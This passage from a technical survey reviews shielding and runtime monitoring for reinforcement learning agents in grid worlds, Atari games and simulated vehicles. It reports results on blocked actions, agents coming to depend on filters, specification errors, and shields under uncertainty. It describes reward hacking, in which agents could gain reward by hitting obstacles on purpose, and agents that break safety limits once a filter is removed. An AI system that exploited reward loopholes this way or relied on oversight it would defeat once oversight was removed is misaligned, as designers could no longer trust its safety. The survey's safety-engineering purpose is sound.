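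Giacobbe and colleagues applied a five-step shield to agents trained with two of the algorithms, deep Q-learning and its later variant IQN. Without further training, both kinds of agent then satisfied all the shallow properties in all 30 playthroughs. Looking three steps ahead was enough to fix the violations the researchers considered simple. The shield also fixed violations of some harder properties that the agents had already satisfied in most playthroughs.

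For many other properties, the five-step shield made no difference. With or without it, the deep Q-learning agent broke 26 of the 43 properties in every playthrough, and the IQN agent broke 21. In Bowling, for example, the player throws the ball hundreds of frames before it misses all the pins, so a five-step shield acts too late to prevent the miss.

Looking further ahead soon takes too much computation. An Atari controller allows up to 18 actions, so there are 5,832 possible sequences of three actions and nearly 1.9 million of five. The shield usually finds a safe sequence long before it has tried them all, but the computation required still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

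A short search also gives a weaker guarantee than a safe set. If every path from a state leads to a violation after six steps, a five-step shield can let the agent enter that state and then be unable to prevent the violation. The hand-built rule for the water tank avoids this problem because its author worked out the consequences of each choice for the whole future. For the gun in Assault, a person could write a similar guard that blocks firing when the heat bar is almost full.

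The agents scored only slightly higher with shielding than without it. Giacobbe and colleagues suggest that this is why training doesn't remove the violations, since an agent that learns from the score gains little by avoiding them.

### Monitors written by hand

*A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues, 2019) tests rules that a person wrote directly. Its system, WiseML, blocks actions and changes rewards. The agent has to cross a two-room grid to reach a goal. A quarter of the free cells contain water, which kills the agent if it steps in. A door separates the rooms, and the agent can't see hazards in the next room unless it turns on a light.

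The researchers wrote five rules as small state machines called monitors:

- The agent must never step into water.
- The light must always be on.
- The light must be on before the agent enters a room.
- If the agent detects a light switch and the light is off, it must use the switch.
- If the agent detects a closed door, it must open it.

The rules rely on their author's knowledge of the grid, such as the fact that water doesn't move and that an agent can always turn or wait, rather than on a separate environment model. Looking one step ahead is therefore enough to keep the agent out of the water. When the agent is about to break a rule, WiseML either carries out a safe action chosen by the author or has the agent choose another. It also subtracts 0.1 points for each attempted violation.

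Mallozzi and colleagues generated 30 random grids for each of five sizes. On every grid, they trained the agent ten times with WiseML and ten times without, for a total of 3,000 runs. They counted a run as converged if the agent learned to reach the goal reliably within a limited number of steps. The table gives the share of runs that converged and the average number of deaths among those that did.

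| Grid size | Converged with WiseML | Converged without | Deaths per run with WiseML | Deaths per run without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 96% | 78% | 0 | 4,484 |
| 9 × 9 | 91% | 48% | 0 | 8,302 |
| 11 × 11 | 81% | 33% | 0 | 5,970 |
| 13 × 13 | 55% | 9% | 0 | 2,664 |
| 15 × 15 | 66% | 2% | 0 | 3,053 |

This is the largest experiment of its kind discussed here, and the agent with WiseML did not die in any run. Mallozzi and colleagues note that this result depends on perfect perception. If the agent's sensors registered water as floor, the rule would not block a step into it.

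Among converged runs, agents with WiseML learned 39 to 55 percent faster, depending on grid size, but this speedup is harder to interpret. The 55 percent figure comes from the largest grids, where only about six of the 300 unshielded runs (2 percent) converged. The difference in convergence rates is much stronger evidence that WiseML helped.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from blocking dangerous actions, because WiseML also added penalties and its rules made the agent open the door and switch on the light. Mallozzi and colleagues describe the rules as unrelated to the agent's task, but the agent has to get through the door to reach the goal. To separate these effects, researchers would need to test the water rule alone, with and without the penalty.

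Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, also designed state machines by hand and wrote the specifications themselves. They gave the agent no model of how the world responds to its actions. Their machines only change rewards. They penalize the agent for breaking a rule but don't block the action, so they are not shields under the definitions used here.

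One method starts with simple rules and replaces them with more detailed ones as the agent learns. In a grid based on the game Minecraft, the agent must at first avoid all lava and monsters called creepers. A later set of rules lets it cross lava once it has taken wood to a workbench, where it could build a bridge. The last set also lets it face a creeper once it has collected wood and iron and visited a smithing table, where it could make a sword. Whenever the rules change, the agent keeps what it learned under the earlier ones.

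Omi and colleagues averaged ten runs for each method. The agent with progressive rules earned about as much as an ordinary learning agent, with far fewer violations. An agent given only the final rules from the start earned less and broke them more often. The agent with progressive rules also had the fewest violations in ViZDoom, a version of the shooting game Doom. There, the agent needs protective equipment to cross lava and a weapon before it opens the door to an enemy.

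The agents still broke rules during training in both worlds, though larger penalties reduced violations in ViZDoom. Omi and colleagues also present a theorem that the policy with the highest expected return is the safest one whenever the penalty value is lower than the ordinary reward. But their proof treats the ordinary reward as the same at every step.

The result can fail when rewards differ. Suppose a safe route earns 1 point per step. A risky route earns 2 points per step, but at each step the agent has a 1 percent chance of falling into lava, after which it earns 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the safe route is worth 10 points and the risky one about 18, so the best policy takes the risky route. A shield that blocks the risky route prevents the fall whatever the rewards are.

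### What small, exactly modeled worlds can and cannot show

When a shield allows no risk and its model matches the simulation exactly, the correctness theorem rules out violations. Alshiekh and colleagues describe their grid models as precise, and MiniGridSafe builds its models from the grids themselves. A run without violations in such a simulation is a useful check that the software works, but it is weak evidence that the shield would prevent violations on a real robot, because the robot's model may leave something out.

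The effects on learning are more informative, because the theorems don't predict them. But they depend heavily on the task. A shield is likely to help most when avoiding danger is the hardest thing the agent has to learn, as in the grid with the hostile drone. Researchers who choose such a world will find a larger benefit than those who choose a game like Seaquest. Five runs per setting can reveal a large difference but can't reliably measure a small one.

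These experiments also provide little direct evidence about hand-built rules. Only Mallozzi and colleagues blocked actions with hand-written rules, and none of the studies compared a hand-written rule with a computed one in the same world. In the water tank, the two would not differ, because both methods produce the same thresholds. Such a comparison would be more useful in a world where the hand-written rule is stricter than necessary, since it could measure how much reward the agent loses to the extra caution.

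Small worlds also make modeling much easier. In a grid, the designer has already decided which features exist and what can happen after each action. An engineer working with a real machine has to make these decisions without a complete list of possible outcomes. The Atari shield avoids these decisions by running the game ahead of time, but a robot can't try an action in the real world and then undo it.

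## Experiments with simulated vehicles and robots

Simulated cars, drones and spacecraft are harder to constrain than grid worlds because their positions and speeds vary continuously and the agent may have to work from images. Experiments with them test whether a constraint prevents violations and whether it helps or hinders learning. As in the grid worlds, the results on learning are more informative.

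### Proved rules for agents that see only images

A shield needs numbers such as the distance to an obstacle, and most researchers read them directly from the simulator's memory. Hunt and colleagues made both the agent and the shield work from images instead. The agent learns from the whole image, while a separate neural network, the object detector, finds only the objects that matter for safety and passes their positions to the shield.

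The researchers trained the detector with one picture of each such object and one picture of the background. They pasted the objects onto the background in random places, sometimes flipped or rotated, to generate as many training images as they needed. For each small patch of a new image, the detector estimates the probability that the center of an object lies there. It reports an object where this probability is at least 0.5 and higher than in the neighboring patches.

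The safety proof by Hunt and colleagues assumes that every detected position lies within a known distance of the true one, but they do not prove this for their network. If the positions of the agent and an obstacle may each be off by 5 centimeters, the true gap may be 10 centimeters smaller than the measured one, so the guard has to subtract 10 centimeters. From this error bound and the usual assumptions of a safe start, an available safe action and an accurate model, they prove that the agent stays safe throughout training. They also prove that if a learning algorithm would find the best policy without the shield, it finds the best safe policy with it.

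People wrote the specifications, the equations of motion and the controllers' options, and Hunt and colleagues took several of the models from earlier verification projects. When the agent picks an unsafe action, the shield substitutes a random safe one. The researchers made the substitute random because, with a fixed one, an unsafe choice would have the same effect as a safe choice, and the agent would have no reason to avoid unsafe choices.

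They tested the method in four simple simulated worlds:

- In XO, the agent gains a point for each X it collects and loses a point for each O it touches. The shield needs the positions of the agent and the O's, but not of the X's.
- In cruise control, a car has to follow another car without hitting it or falling too far behind.
- In goal finding, the agent has to reach a goal without touching any obstacle, and a collision ends the episode.
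- In "pointmesses", the agent has to clean up messes and then reach a goal, again among obstacles.

The table gives the median of at least four training runs in each world. The unsafe actions are totals for the whole of training.

| World | Unsafe actions without the rule | Unsafe actions with the rule | Final reward without the rule | Final reward with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XO | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
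| Cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Goal finding | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Pointmesses | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

The zeros show that the error margin was large enough in these worlds. But the conditions were favorable, because objects never changed size and the detector had been trained on pictures of the same objects it had to find.

The rule clearly improved the final reward only in cruise control. Hunt and colleagues note that a safe policy that also gets the most reward is very easy to learn there, so blocking unsafe actions probably steers the agent toward higher reward. In goal finding and pointmesses, agents struggled with or without a shield, so their similar rewards are weak evidence of how much the rule would reduce a more capable agent's reward.

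### A world in which breaking the rule pays

When the agent hits an obstacle in pointmesses, the episode continues, the obstacle disappears, and a random number of new messes appear in its place. The agent earns reward for each mess it cleans up, so it can earn more by hitting obstacles on purpose. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means collecting reward through behavior the designers did not want.

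To set a large enough penalty for collisions, the designer would have to know how many messes a collision creates. Hunt and colleagues make the same point about cars, where a designer would have to choose how to trade off a pedestrian's life against battery efficiency.

The shielded agents took no unsafe actions in this world, even though the reward favored such actions. But the unshielded agents also ended with a negative reward, so they had not learned to exploit the loophole well. A stronger test would use an agent that gains reward from collisions when unshielded.

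### Shields that relax as measurements come in

All these rules use fixed models, unlike the adaptive shields of Feng and colleagues. An expert writes an adaptive shield's guard with unknown quantities in it, and writes instructions for calculating bounds on those quantities from measurements. Software turns these into a shield and a list of statements that the expert has to prove. The specification, the model and the rule are all hand-written.

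One example is a train on a track whose slope varies and is unknown. Let f(x) be the acceleration that the slope adds at position x, which is positive when the track runs downhill. The expert knows that f never exceeds F and changes by at most k per meter of track.

A fixed shield would assume the steepest slope everywhere. If the brakes slow the train at a rate of B on level track, it can count on a rate of only B − F, so from speed v it may need

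d = v²/(2(B − F))

meters to stop. The adaptive shield also uses y, an upper bound on f at the train's current position. Since the train is certain to stop within d meters, f can rise by at most kd along the way. The train can therefore stop within

v²/(2(B − min(F, y + kd)))

meters. Suppose the train moves at 20 m/s, B is 1 m/s² and F is 0.4 m/s², which corresponds to a downhill slope of about 4 percent. The fixed shield has to allow 333 meters for stopping. If the train knows that f is at most 0.1 m/s² here and changes by at most 0.03 m/s² per 100 meters, f stays below 0.2 m/s² until the train stops, and 250 meters are enough. As with the simpler train guard, the train may accelerate only if it could still stop in time at the end of the control cycle.

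The bound y comes from noisy measurements of f. A measurement taken some distance away also counts, but the shield has to add k for every meter between that place and the train. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average of n measurements gives the bound

average of (measured value + k × distance) + zσ/√n,

where z depends on the accepted probability of error. With a probability of one in 100 million, z is about 5.6. If σ is 0.05 m/s², a single measurement needs a margin of 0.28 m/s², which makes it nearly useless. Averaging 25 measurements cuts the margin to 0.056 m/s². If they come from an average of 25 meters away, the distance adds less than 0.01 m/s². Using many more measurements would reduce the noise further but bring in places farther from the train.

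Every new bound of this kind might be wrong, so the expert limits the total probability of error, typically to one in a million. If each bound has a one in 100 million chance of being wrong, this limit allows 100 bounds. After that, the shield accepts no more measurements. The train can still use its old bounds without adding to the probability of error, but they loosen as it moves away from the places where it took the measurements.

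The agent can learn when to use this budget and how much weight to give each measurement. To keep the guarantee valid, Feng and colleagues require it to make these choices before it receives the measured values. Otherwise, it could keep the readings that suggest a gentle slope and discard the rest. They also forbid reusing a measurement in a later control cycle, because an earlier reading may have influenced where the train went next.

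An adaptive shield allows better performance than a fixed shield that assumes the worst slope, because a train that must allow 333 meters for stopping has to brake earlier than one that can rely on 250. It is not safer, however. If the model is correct, the fixed shield never fails, whereas the adaptive one allows a tiny risk of failure in exchange for more freedom. Feng and colleagues demonstrate the adaptive method's safety in four case studies, and in some of them the agent learns how to allocate its own error budget.

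### Masking, replacement and projection compared

Hunt and colleagues used replacement. Krasowski and colleagues compared it with masking and projection on the same tasks. For this comparison, people wrote the equations of motion, and a program computed the safe set. Although the rule was not hand-built, the comparison is still useful to people who write rules by hand because it addresses what should happen when a rule forbids an action.

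The researchers trained agents on two tasks, keeping a pendulum upright and holding a simulated quadrotor near a fixed point under random disturbances. They used deep Q-learning, two versions of proximal policy optimization (PPO), and two newer algorithms for continuous actions, TD3 and SAC. They trained ten agents for each combination of algorithm and method.

No shielded agent violated the safety specification, while unshielded agents violated it during training even after their learning had leveled off. In tests of the trained quadrotor agents, the three unshielded algorithms with continuous actions had violation rates of 94 to 96 percent. The table shows the average reward in those tests and, in parentheses, the share of steps in which the shield changed the action. Rewards closer to zero are better. These agents received no penalty for interventions.

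| Algorithm | No shield | Random safe action | Fallback action | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.86 | −0.39 (23%) | −0.27 (27%) | −0.31 (47%) |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.26 (5%) | −0.25 (26%) |
| SAC | −0.88 | −0.15 (5%) | −0.21 (17%) | −0.20 (52%) |

Every shield in the table greatly improved the reward, probably because a quadrotor that stays in the safe set also stays fairly close to its target. The result might not carry over to a task like pointmesses, where the reward favors unsafe actions.

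Averaged over all five algorithms, replacement performed best, and Krasowski and colleagues found it the easiest method to program for continuous actions. Projection intervened more often because an action at the edge of the safe range often leaves the agent with few safe actions at the next step. Small rounding errors also sometimes left the projection calculation without a solution, so the shield still needed a backup.

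Masking gave mixed results. It scored −0.16 with TD3, better than any other method in the table, but −0.43 with continuous PPO, worse than any other shield. One likely reason is how the researchers extended masking to continuous actions. They shrink the agent's full range of actions to a safe range with the same center. If actions run from −10 to 10 and only those from −2 to 8 are safe, the agent may use only those from −2 to 2. If an expert's guard sets a one-sided limit, such as a maximum acceleration, the agent would lose many safe actions this way.

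The benefit of penalizing interventions varied. For continuous PPO with random replacement, the penalty raised the reward from −0.39 to −0.28 and cut the share of changed actions from 23 to 10 percent. With projection, the penalty did not benefit the same algorithm.

The results also depended on which action the agent learned from. When the researchers trained continuous PPO as if it had chosen the random substitute itself, the shield had to change 86 percent of the trained agent's actions, so the agent was safe only because of the shield. Training on the substitutes violates PPO's assumption that its training data come from its own current policy.

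### Whether agents come to depend on the shield

An agent that relies on its shield is safe while the shield works, but may not be if the shield fails or someone removes it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to find out how often this reliance develops, in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. Run-time assurance is an engineering term for a filter that works like a post-shield. An ablation study removes parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes.

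The agents had to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 meters from its target and had to slow down as it got closer, with a speed limit of about 0.4 m/s at 100 meters. The researchers trained agents with PPO and SAC, with and without a filter, and with and without penalties. They trained ten agents for each of 88 setups and tested each agent 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

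The experiments used several kinds of filter. One checks a hand-written inequality and switches to a backup controller if the spacecraft is about to violate it. Another instead simulates the backup controller to check whether it could still keep the spacecraft safe. The table shows results for PPO in two-dimensional docking. The agents in the first two rows trained without a filter, and their tests with a filter used the one that simulates the backup controller.

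| Filter in training | Penalty in training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Violations per trip, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 73% | 27% | 144 |
| None | For each violation | 91% | 93% | 1 |
| Simulated backup | None | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Simulated backup | For each intervention | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Hand-written inequality | None | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Hand-written inequality | For each intervention | 88% | 89% | 1 |

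Agents trained with the simulated backup and no penalty docked in 92 percent of trips with the filter on and 34 percent with it off. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop, because both tests used the same agents. Dependence on the filter did not appear in every experiment. On the pendulum, PPO agents trained with a filter succeeded every time with or without it, unless they had learned from the filter's actions instead of their own. In three-dimensional docking with the simulated backup and a penalty, they succeeded in 89 percent of trips with the filter and 92 percent without. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent, and that the random starting point of training affects which ones do.

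An agent can depend on the filter for safety even if it usually succeeds without it. Agents trained with the hand-written inequality and no penalty still docked in 83 percent of trips when the filter was removed, but they broke the speed limits 155 times per trip. Training with a penalty for each intervention reduced that number to about one. The penalty helped less with a third kind of filter, which changes each action as little as possible. When that filter was removed, penalized agents docked in 80 percent of trips but committed 153 violations per trip.

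Hamilton and colleagues write that only agents trained with a filter can become dependent on it. But the agents in the first row of the table never trained with a filter, and their success rate still fell from 73 to 27 percent without one. This suggests another explanation for the drop. Nothing in their training penalized speeding on the way to the target, so they probably never learned to avoid it. The agents trained with the simulated backup did no worse than this when the filter was off. In this case, training with the filter didn't make agents less safe than ordinary agents, but it didn't teach them the rule.

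Smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. For each of four filter types, the researchers trained a separate group of ten agents with no filter or penalty. Although the filter played no part in their training, the groups' success rates without a filter ranged from 20 to 47 percent. The penalty was 0.001 points for an intervention but at least 0.1 for exceeding the speed limit, so the comparison between penalized agents with and without a filter also partly reflects the size of the penalty.

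The comparison is weak evidence about SAC, which rarely docked in any setup. The researchers had reused reward values chosen for PPO. PPO agents that learned from the filter's action instead of their own almost never docked, even with the filter on. This result, at least, agrees with the quadrotor benchmark.

### Whether a filter improves learning

Hamilton and colleagues found that training with a penalty for violations and no filter most reliably produced agents that performed well without a filter. Training with both a filter and a penalty often worked slightly better for PPO but worse for SAC. They conclude that a well-designed reward generally matters more for learning than safe exploration. But a penalty alone can't prevent violations during training.

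Hamilton and colleagues also give a reason to distrust some earlier reports that safety methods speed up learning. When they tried to repeat published studies with the original code, they found comparisons that gave the safe agents an unfair advantage. Some safe agents started from easier positions than the ordinary agents, and some ordinary agents had to learn to recover from crashes that should have ended the episode. In other cases, the original researchers had tuned the settings only for their own method. Once Hamilton and colleagues corrected for such differences, almost all the improvements disappeared.

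Later evidence is more favorable to filters. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), agents control a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole, and a quadrotor. They choose each command and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits reduce communication. When the researchers removed the safety filter and its penalty, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for the pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for the cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for the quadrotor. Position control also worsened, with the measured deviation about doubling for the cart and tripling for the quadrotor. Because the filter and penalty were removed together, either could account for the difference. The docking results suggest that the penalty may be responsible for much of it.

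## When the specification, the model or the sensors are wrong

The train proof and the exhaustive check of the water tank both compare a rule with a specification and a model that people wrote. Neither can detect a hazard missing from the specification, brakes that are weaker than modeled, or a sensor reading that arrives late.

### A correct rule for the wrong specification

Suppose a thin mast stands in cell 4E, just north of the building the drone has to pass, and the person who labeled the map missed it. In cell 4D, the rule from the earlier example allows the drone only to move north. That action takes it into the mast unless the wind diverts it to 5E. A proof or an exhaustive check would find no fault, because the specification treats 4E as open air.

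Labeling the mast and repeating the backward marking gives a very different rule.

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | north, east | north, east | north | mast | open |
| D | north, east | north | newly dangerous | newly dangerous | building |
| C | north | newly dangerous | newly dangerous | dangerous | building |
| B | newly dangerous | newly dangerous | dangerous | dangerous | building |
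| A | newly dangerous | dangerous | dangerous | dangerous | building |

The missing label had hidden seven dangerous cells. One of them is 1A, so no rule can guarantee that a drone starting there stays safe with these two actions.

A specification can also omit a whole feature. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a car one meter from a wall. The car is safe if parked but lethal at high speed, and a specification that mentions only position doesn't distinguish these cases. The paper adds limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). A program calculates these quantities from successive positions. If the last three positions are s₀, s₁ and s₂, one time step apart, the acceleration is s₂ − 2s₁ + s₀.

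Suppose a robot carries glass along a row of cells toward a wall in cell 10, moving up to three cells per step. A rule that only limits position lets it move from cell 6 to cell 9 and stop there on the next step. Its speed then drops from three cells per step to zero, an acceleration of −3, which might break the glass. If acceleration is limited to 1 in either direction, the robot has to slow to two cells per step and then to one before it stops, so it can travel at three cells per step only as far as cell 6.

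Cano and colleagues prove that a shield must remember the last two positions to enforce a limit on acceleration and the last three to enforce a limit on jerk. Their program computes the shield's rule from limits and a model written by a person, who still has to realize that acceleration matters.

### Reviewing and explaining a rule

Someone who knows about the mast could notice the mistake by reading the rule, but only if the rule is readable. Computed shields are usually large lookup tables. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) turns such tables into decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. People write the specification and the model, and can suggest quantities for the questions, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle.

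The explanation has three levels. The first tree sorts states into safe, critical, dangerous and unsafe. In a critical state, the shield allows some actions and blocks others. The second tree explains which actions it allows. The third shows what could happen after a blocked action, even if the agent then behaves as safely as possible.

In one example, a car is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 meters. The second allows only braking because the distance is less than 5 meters. The third shows that if the car keeps its speed, it will be at position 5 one step later, and even braking will then end in a collision.

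For a simulated three-lane highway on which the car can change speed, the lookup table had 232,216 entries. A single tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes. With separate levels, the first tree had 57 nodes and the second-level trees averaged 45. The trees match the table exactly.

A short explanation of a specification can expose a questionable choice. For example, the highway specification requires a distance of 20 meters between cars, which travel at up to 29 m/s. A reviewer who saw both numbers might ask whether a gap of less than 0.7 seconds at top speed is enough.

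Rieder and colleagues did not test whether people find such mistakes. They measured explainability by tree size and left a user study for future work. Smaller trees are easier to read, but it remains unknown how many specification errors a reader would catch. An explanation also can't include a hazard that nobody modeled. For the drone, a tree would class 4E as safe, and only a reader who already knew about the mast could notice the error. A hand-built guard such as "the row number must exceed the column number" is already short, but its readers face the same difficulty.

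Reviewers can find hazards they have forgotten by running the specification on records of past accidents and near misses. If the specification classes an accident as safe, something is missing.

### What happens outside the model

The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues stops restricting the agent once the environment departs from its model. The cause is their definition of a safe game state, which requires that either

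- the specification still holds, or
- the environment has already done something that the model excludes.

Behavior that breaks the model leads to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a "paradise state", from which the agent always wins. They chose this because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. If such behavior counted as a loss, the environment could win from any state by breaking the model, and no action would ever be safe.

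Suppose a new pump fills the water tank at 2.5 liters a second instead of the assumed maximum of 2. The agent opens the valve at 93 liters, as the rule allows. If nobody draws water, the level reaches 95.5 liters after one second, 98 after two and 100.5 after three. The tank overflows even though the shield applied its rule correctly.

The mismatch shows in the readings before the overflow, because the first rise of 2.5 liters is already impossible in the model. If the program rounds down to whole liters, the first rise looks like 2 liters, which is allowed, and the mismatch appears only in the next second, when the reading jumps from 95 to 98. Closing the valve then would still prevent the overflow, but it would break the three-second rule that protects the valve.

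### Model monitors

After each action, a model monitor automatically checks whether the model could have produced the observed change. For the train, if t seconds have passed and the chosen acceleration was a, the new position x⁺ and speed v⁺ must satisfy

x⁺ = x + vt + at²/2, v⁺ = v + at, v⁺ ≥ 0 and t ≤ T.

ModelPlex can derive and prove this condition, as it does for controller monitors.

A monitor's warning may come too late for the system to respond safely. Suppose a train moving at 20 m/s has 210 meters left and applies brakes that should slow it at 1 m/s². On wet rails, they slow it at only 0.6 m/s². After one second the speed is 19.4 m/s instead of 19, so the monitor returns false, but the train now needs about 314 meters to stop and has only 190. A monitor is most useful if it detects the weak brakes while the train can still stop in time, for example during a brake test at the start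 of the trip.

Real measurements never match an equation exactly, so without some tolerance the monitor would raise an alarm at nearly every step. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* describes a way to add a noise term to the equations and change the guards and the proof to match. A wider tolerance requires more restrictive guards.

### Acting safely under several models

In the same 2019 paper, Fulton and Platzer use model monitors to choose among several possible models. Each candidate comes with its own proved controller. People can write the candidates, or software can generate them by modifying an existing model and its proof together. The learning program then repeats three steps:

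1. Allow only actions that every remaining candidate considers safe.
2. Carry out one of these actions and observe the result.
3. Discard every candidate that could not have produced that result.

Suppose the train's brakes may slow it at 0.5, 0.75 or 1 m/s². At 20 m/s, the stopping distances are 400, 267 and 200 meters, so the rule must at first allow 400 meters. One second of braking lowers the speed to 19.5, 19.25 or 19 m/s, so a measurement of 19 m/s rules out the two lower braking rates. The train then needs 180.5 meters to stop, rather than the 361 it would need at 0.5 m/s².

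A second version of the algorithm favors actions whose outcomes differ between the candidate models. Fulton and Platzer prove that this version eventually eliminates all but the true model if, in every state, each false model can be ruled out by an action that is safe under all the candidates.

The researchers tested the approach on simulated cruise control in which an unknown factor multiplied every acceleration command. The factor could change between episodes but not during one. The agent never violated the safety specification. Over 1,000 training episodes, it crashed 204 fewer times than an agent using their earlier method, and it earned more reward.

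The safety theorem requires the true model to be among the candidates. If the train's brakes actually deliver 0.6 m/s², one test eliminates all three candidates. The published algorithm allows any action that is safe under every remaining model, so when no models remain, it allows every action and protection disappears, as with the paradise state. A designer can prevent this by adding an instruction to brake and call for help when no models remain.

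### Estimating the probabilities from data

When a specification allows some risk, the model must include probabilities, which people can rarely supply from knowledge alone. Two methods published in 2026 estimate them from data. In both, people write the specification and choose the states and actions, and a program computes the rule.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) collect the data before training, which requires a simulator where they can try every action in every state. They use the results to calculate an interval for each transition probability, then design the shield for the worst values within those intervals.

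The intervals have to be wide because all of them must be correct at once. Suppose a model has 10,000 possible transitions and its author wants 95 percent confidence in the whole model. Each interval is then allowed only a 0.000005 probability of being wrong. If an action leads to no crash in 100 trials, its crash probability could still be as high as 12 percent. After 10,000 trials without a crash, the upper limit falls to 0.13 percent.

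No number of trials can prove that a transition is impossible, so the method also requires either a list of possible transitions or a known minimum probability for every transition that can occur. If that minimum is 1 percent, for example, enough trials make it very unlikely that a possible transition has gone unseen.

Under these assumptions, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, at the chosen confidence level, every policy the shield permits stays within the risk limit. The agent must declare in advance how it will divide its remaining risk allowance among the possible next states. The shield in the two-room example lacked this information.

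They tested the method on variants of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and the game Pacman, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each pair of state and action. For some tasks, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the risk limit. When a shield could be built, it stayed within the limit, and larger samples brought the agent's reward closer to what it earned with the true probabilities. A shield that used the best single estimate of each probability often exceeded the limit with small and medium samples, although its agents often earned more reward. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the proof supports the guarantee more strongly than the tests do.

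A robot learning outside a simulator can't try every action in every state beforehand. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the possible transitions are known and estimate their probabilities from data collected while the agent learns. The program updates these estimates and computes a new shield every 1,000 episodes.

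The first shield has no data, so it rates nearly every action as too risky. When no action meets the limit, the shield allows the one it rates safest and any others within 1 percentage point of it. Until the first update, it used this fallback most of the time. The agent also picks a random action without the shield in 5 percent of its steps, or about five times in a 100-step episode. When the shield restricted random choices too, the agent tended to stop exploring once it found one permitted route.

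This method therefore accepts some violations during training. The researchers tested it in five worlds and repeated each setup 100 times. In most of the worlds, it allowed about as many violations during training as a shield that knew the true probabilities. In "crossroads", where the agent commits to one of two long roads, the final policy was unsafe in 40 percent of episodes without a shield and in none with the adaptive shield. In "gravity", where the agent flies past checkpoints near a gravity well, the share of unsafe episodes fell from 99 to 4 percent.

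The adaptive shield did not help in every task. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3 percent of episodes, above the shield's limit of 5 percent. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first finds an imperfect route and gathers data there. That route then looks safer than unexplored alternatives, so the cautious shield keeps the agent on it.

### Sensors that leave the state uncertain

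The methods so far assume that the agent's state is known. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2023), Carr, Jansen and colleagues handle ambiguous sensors by tracking every state the agent could be in. After each action, their program lists all possible next states and removes those that don't fit the new observation. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every remaining state.

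Suppose the building has no mast, as in the original example, and the drone can read its row but not its column. It starts in 1B and flies north, so it may be in 1C or 2C. It then flies east and finds that it is still in row C, so it may be in 2C or 3C. The rule allows flying east from 2C but not from 3C, so the drone has to fly north.

A set of possible states can be dangerous even if every state in it is safe. For example, a robot might not be able to tell which of two corridors it is in. If only turning left is safe in the first and only turning right is safe in the second, no single action is safe in both.

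The shield requires a model of which transitions are possible, but not of how likely they are. If the specification only forbids bad states, the model can include transitions that never occur. If the agent must also reach a target, the model must contain exactly the transitions that are possible. Even then, the proof shows only that the agent eventually reaches the target and sets no limit on how long that takes.

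Carr and colleagues tested agents in six grid worlds with sparse rewards. People supplied the specifications and models, and a program computed the shields within a few minutes. Averaged over the six worlds, an unshielded agent violated the specification in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes and another 1,023 times after training. The shielded agent never violated it during or after training. Telling an unshielded agent which states it might be in helped it learn but did not make it safe.

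The guarantee covers imprecise sensors only if the model describes their errors. If a sensor reports row C when the drone is in row B, and the model doesn't allow for that error, the shield removes the drone's true position from the set of possible positions and checks actions only against those that remain. The image-based shield of Hunt and colleagues likewise depends on its assumed error bound.

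### Observations that arrive late

A delay also leaves the current state uncertain. If the drone's position arrives one step late, it still receives 1B after flying north from 1B. It may be in 1C or 2C, so its next action has to be safe in both.

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) computes shields that remain safe up to a chosen maximum observation delay. The shield stores the actions taken since the last known state and accounts for everything the environment could have done since then. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the delay. To limit this growth, the program first solves the problem without a delay, then lengthens the delay one step at a time. A state that is dangerous with a short delay is also dangerous with a longer one, so the program can drop it before continuing.

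One study tested shields in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a driver modified to be reckless. The specifications and simple models were written by hand, and the models overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking. In one scenario, the car approached pedestrians who could move up to 1 meter in any direction during each half-second step. If position reports arrive three steps late, a pedestrian could be 3 meters from the last reported position, so a shield that needs a 5-meter gap has to react when the reported gap is still 8 meters.

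Longer delays made the shield brake earlier and for longer. In a second scenario, at an intersection, the shield also switched on and off several times because it guarded against a worst case that often did not occur. Computing the pedestrian shield took 0.8 seconds with no delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps.

The car avoided every collision at the intersection and never violated the pedestrian specification. But the pedestrian shield occasionally had no action to allow, because the model rounded positions and speeds. In those cases the guarantee no longer held, and the car avoided violations through luck or the model's other safety margins. Cano Córdoba and colleagues did not report how often such cases occurred.

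### Rules that are too cautious

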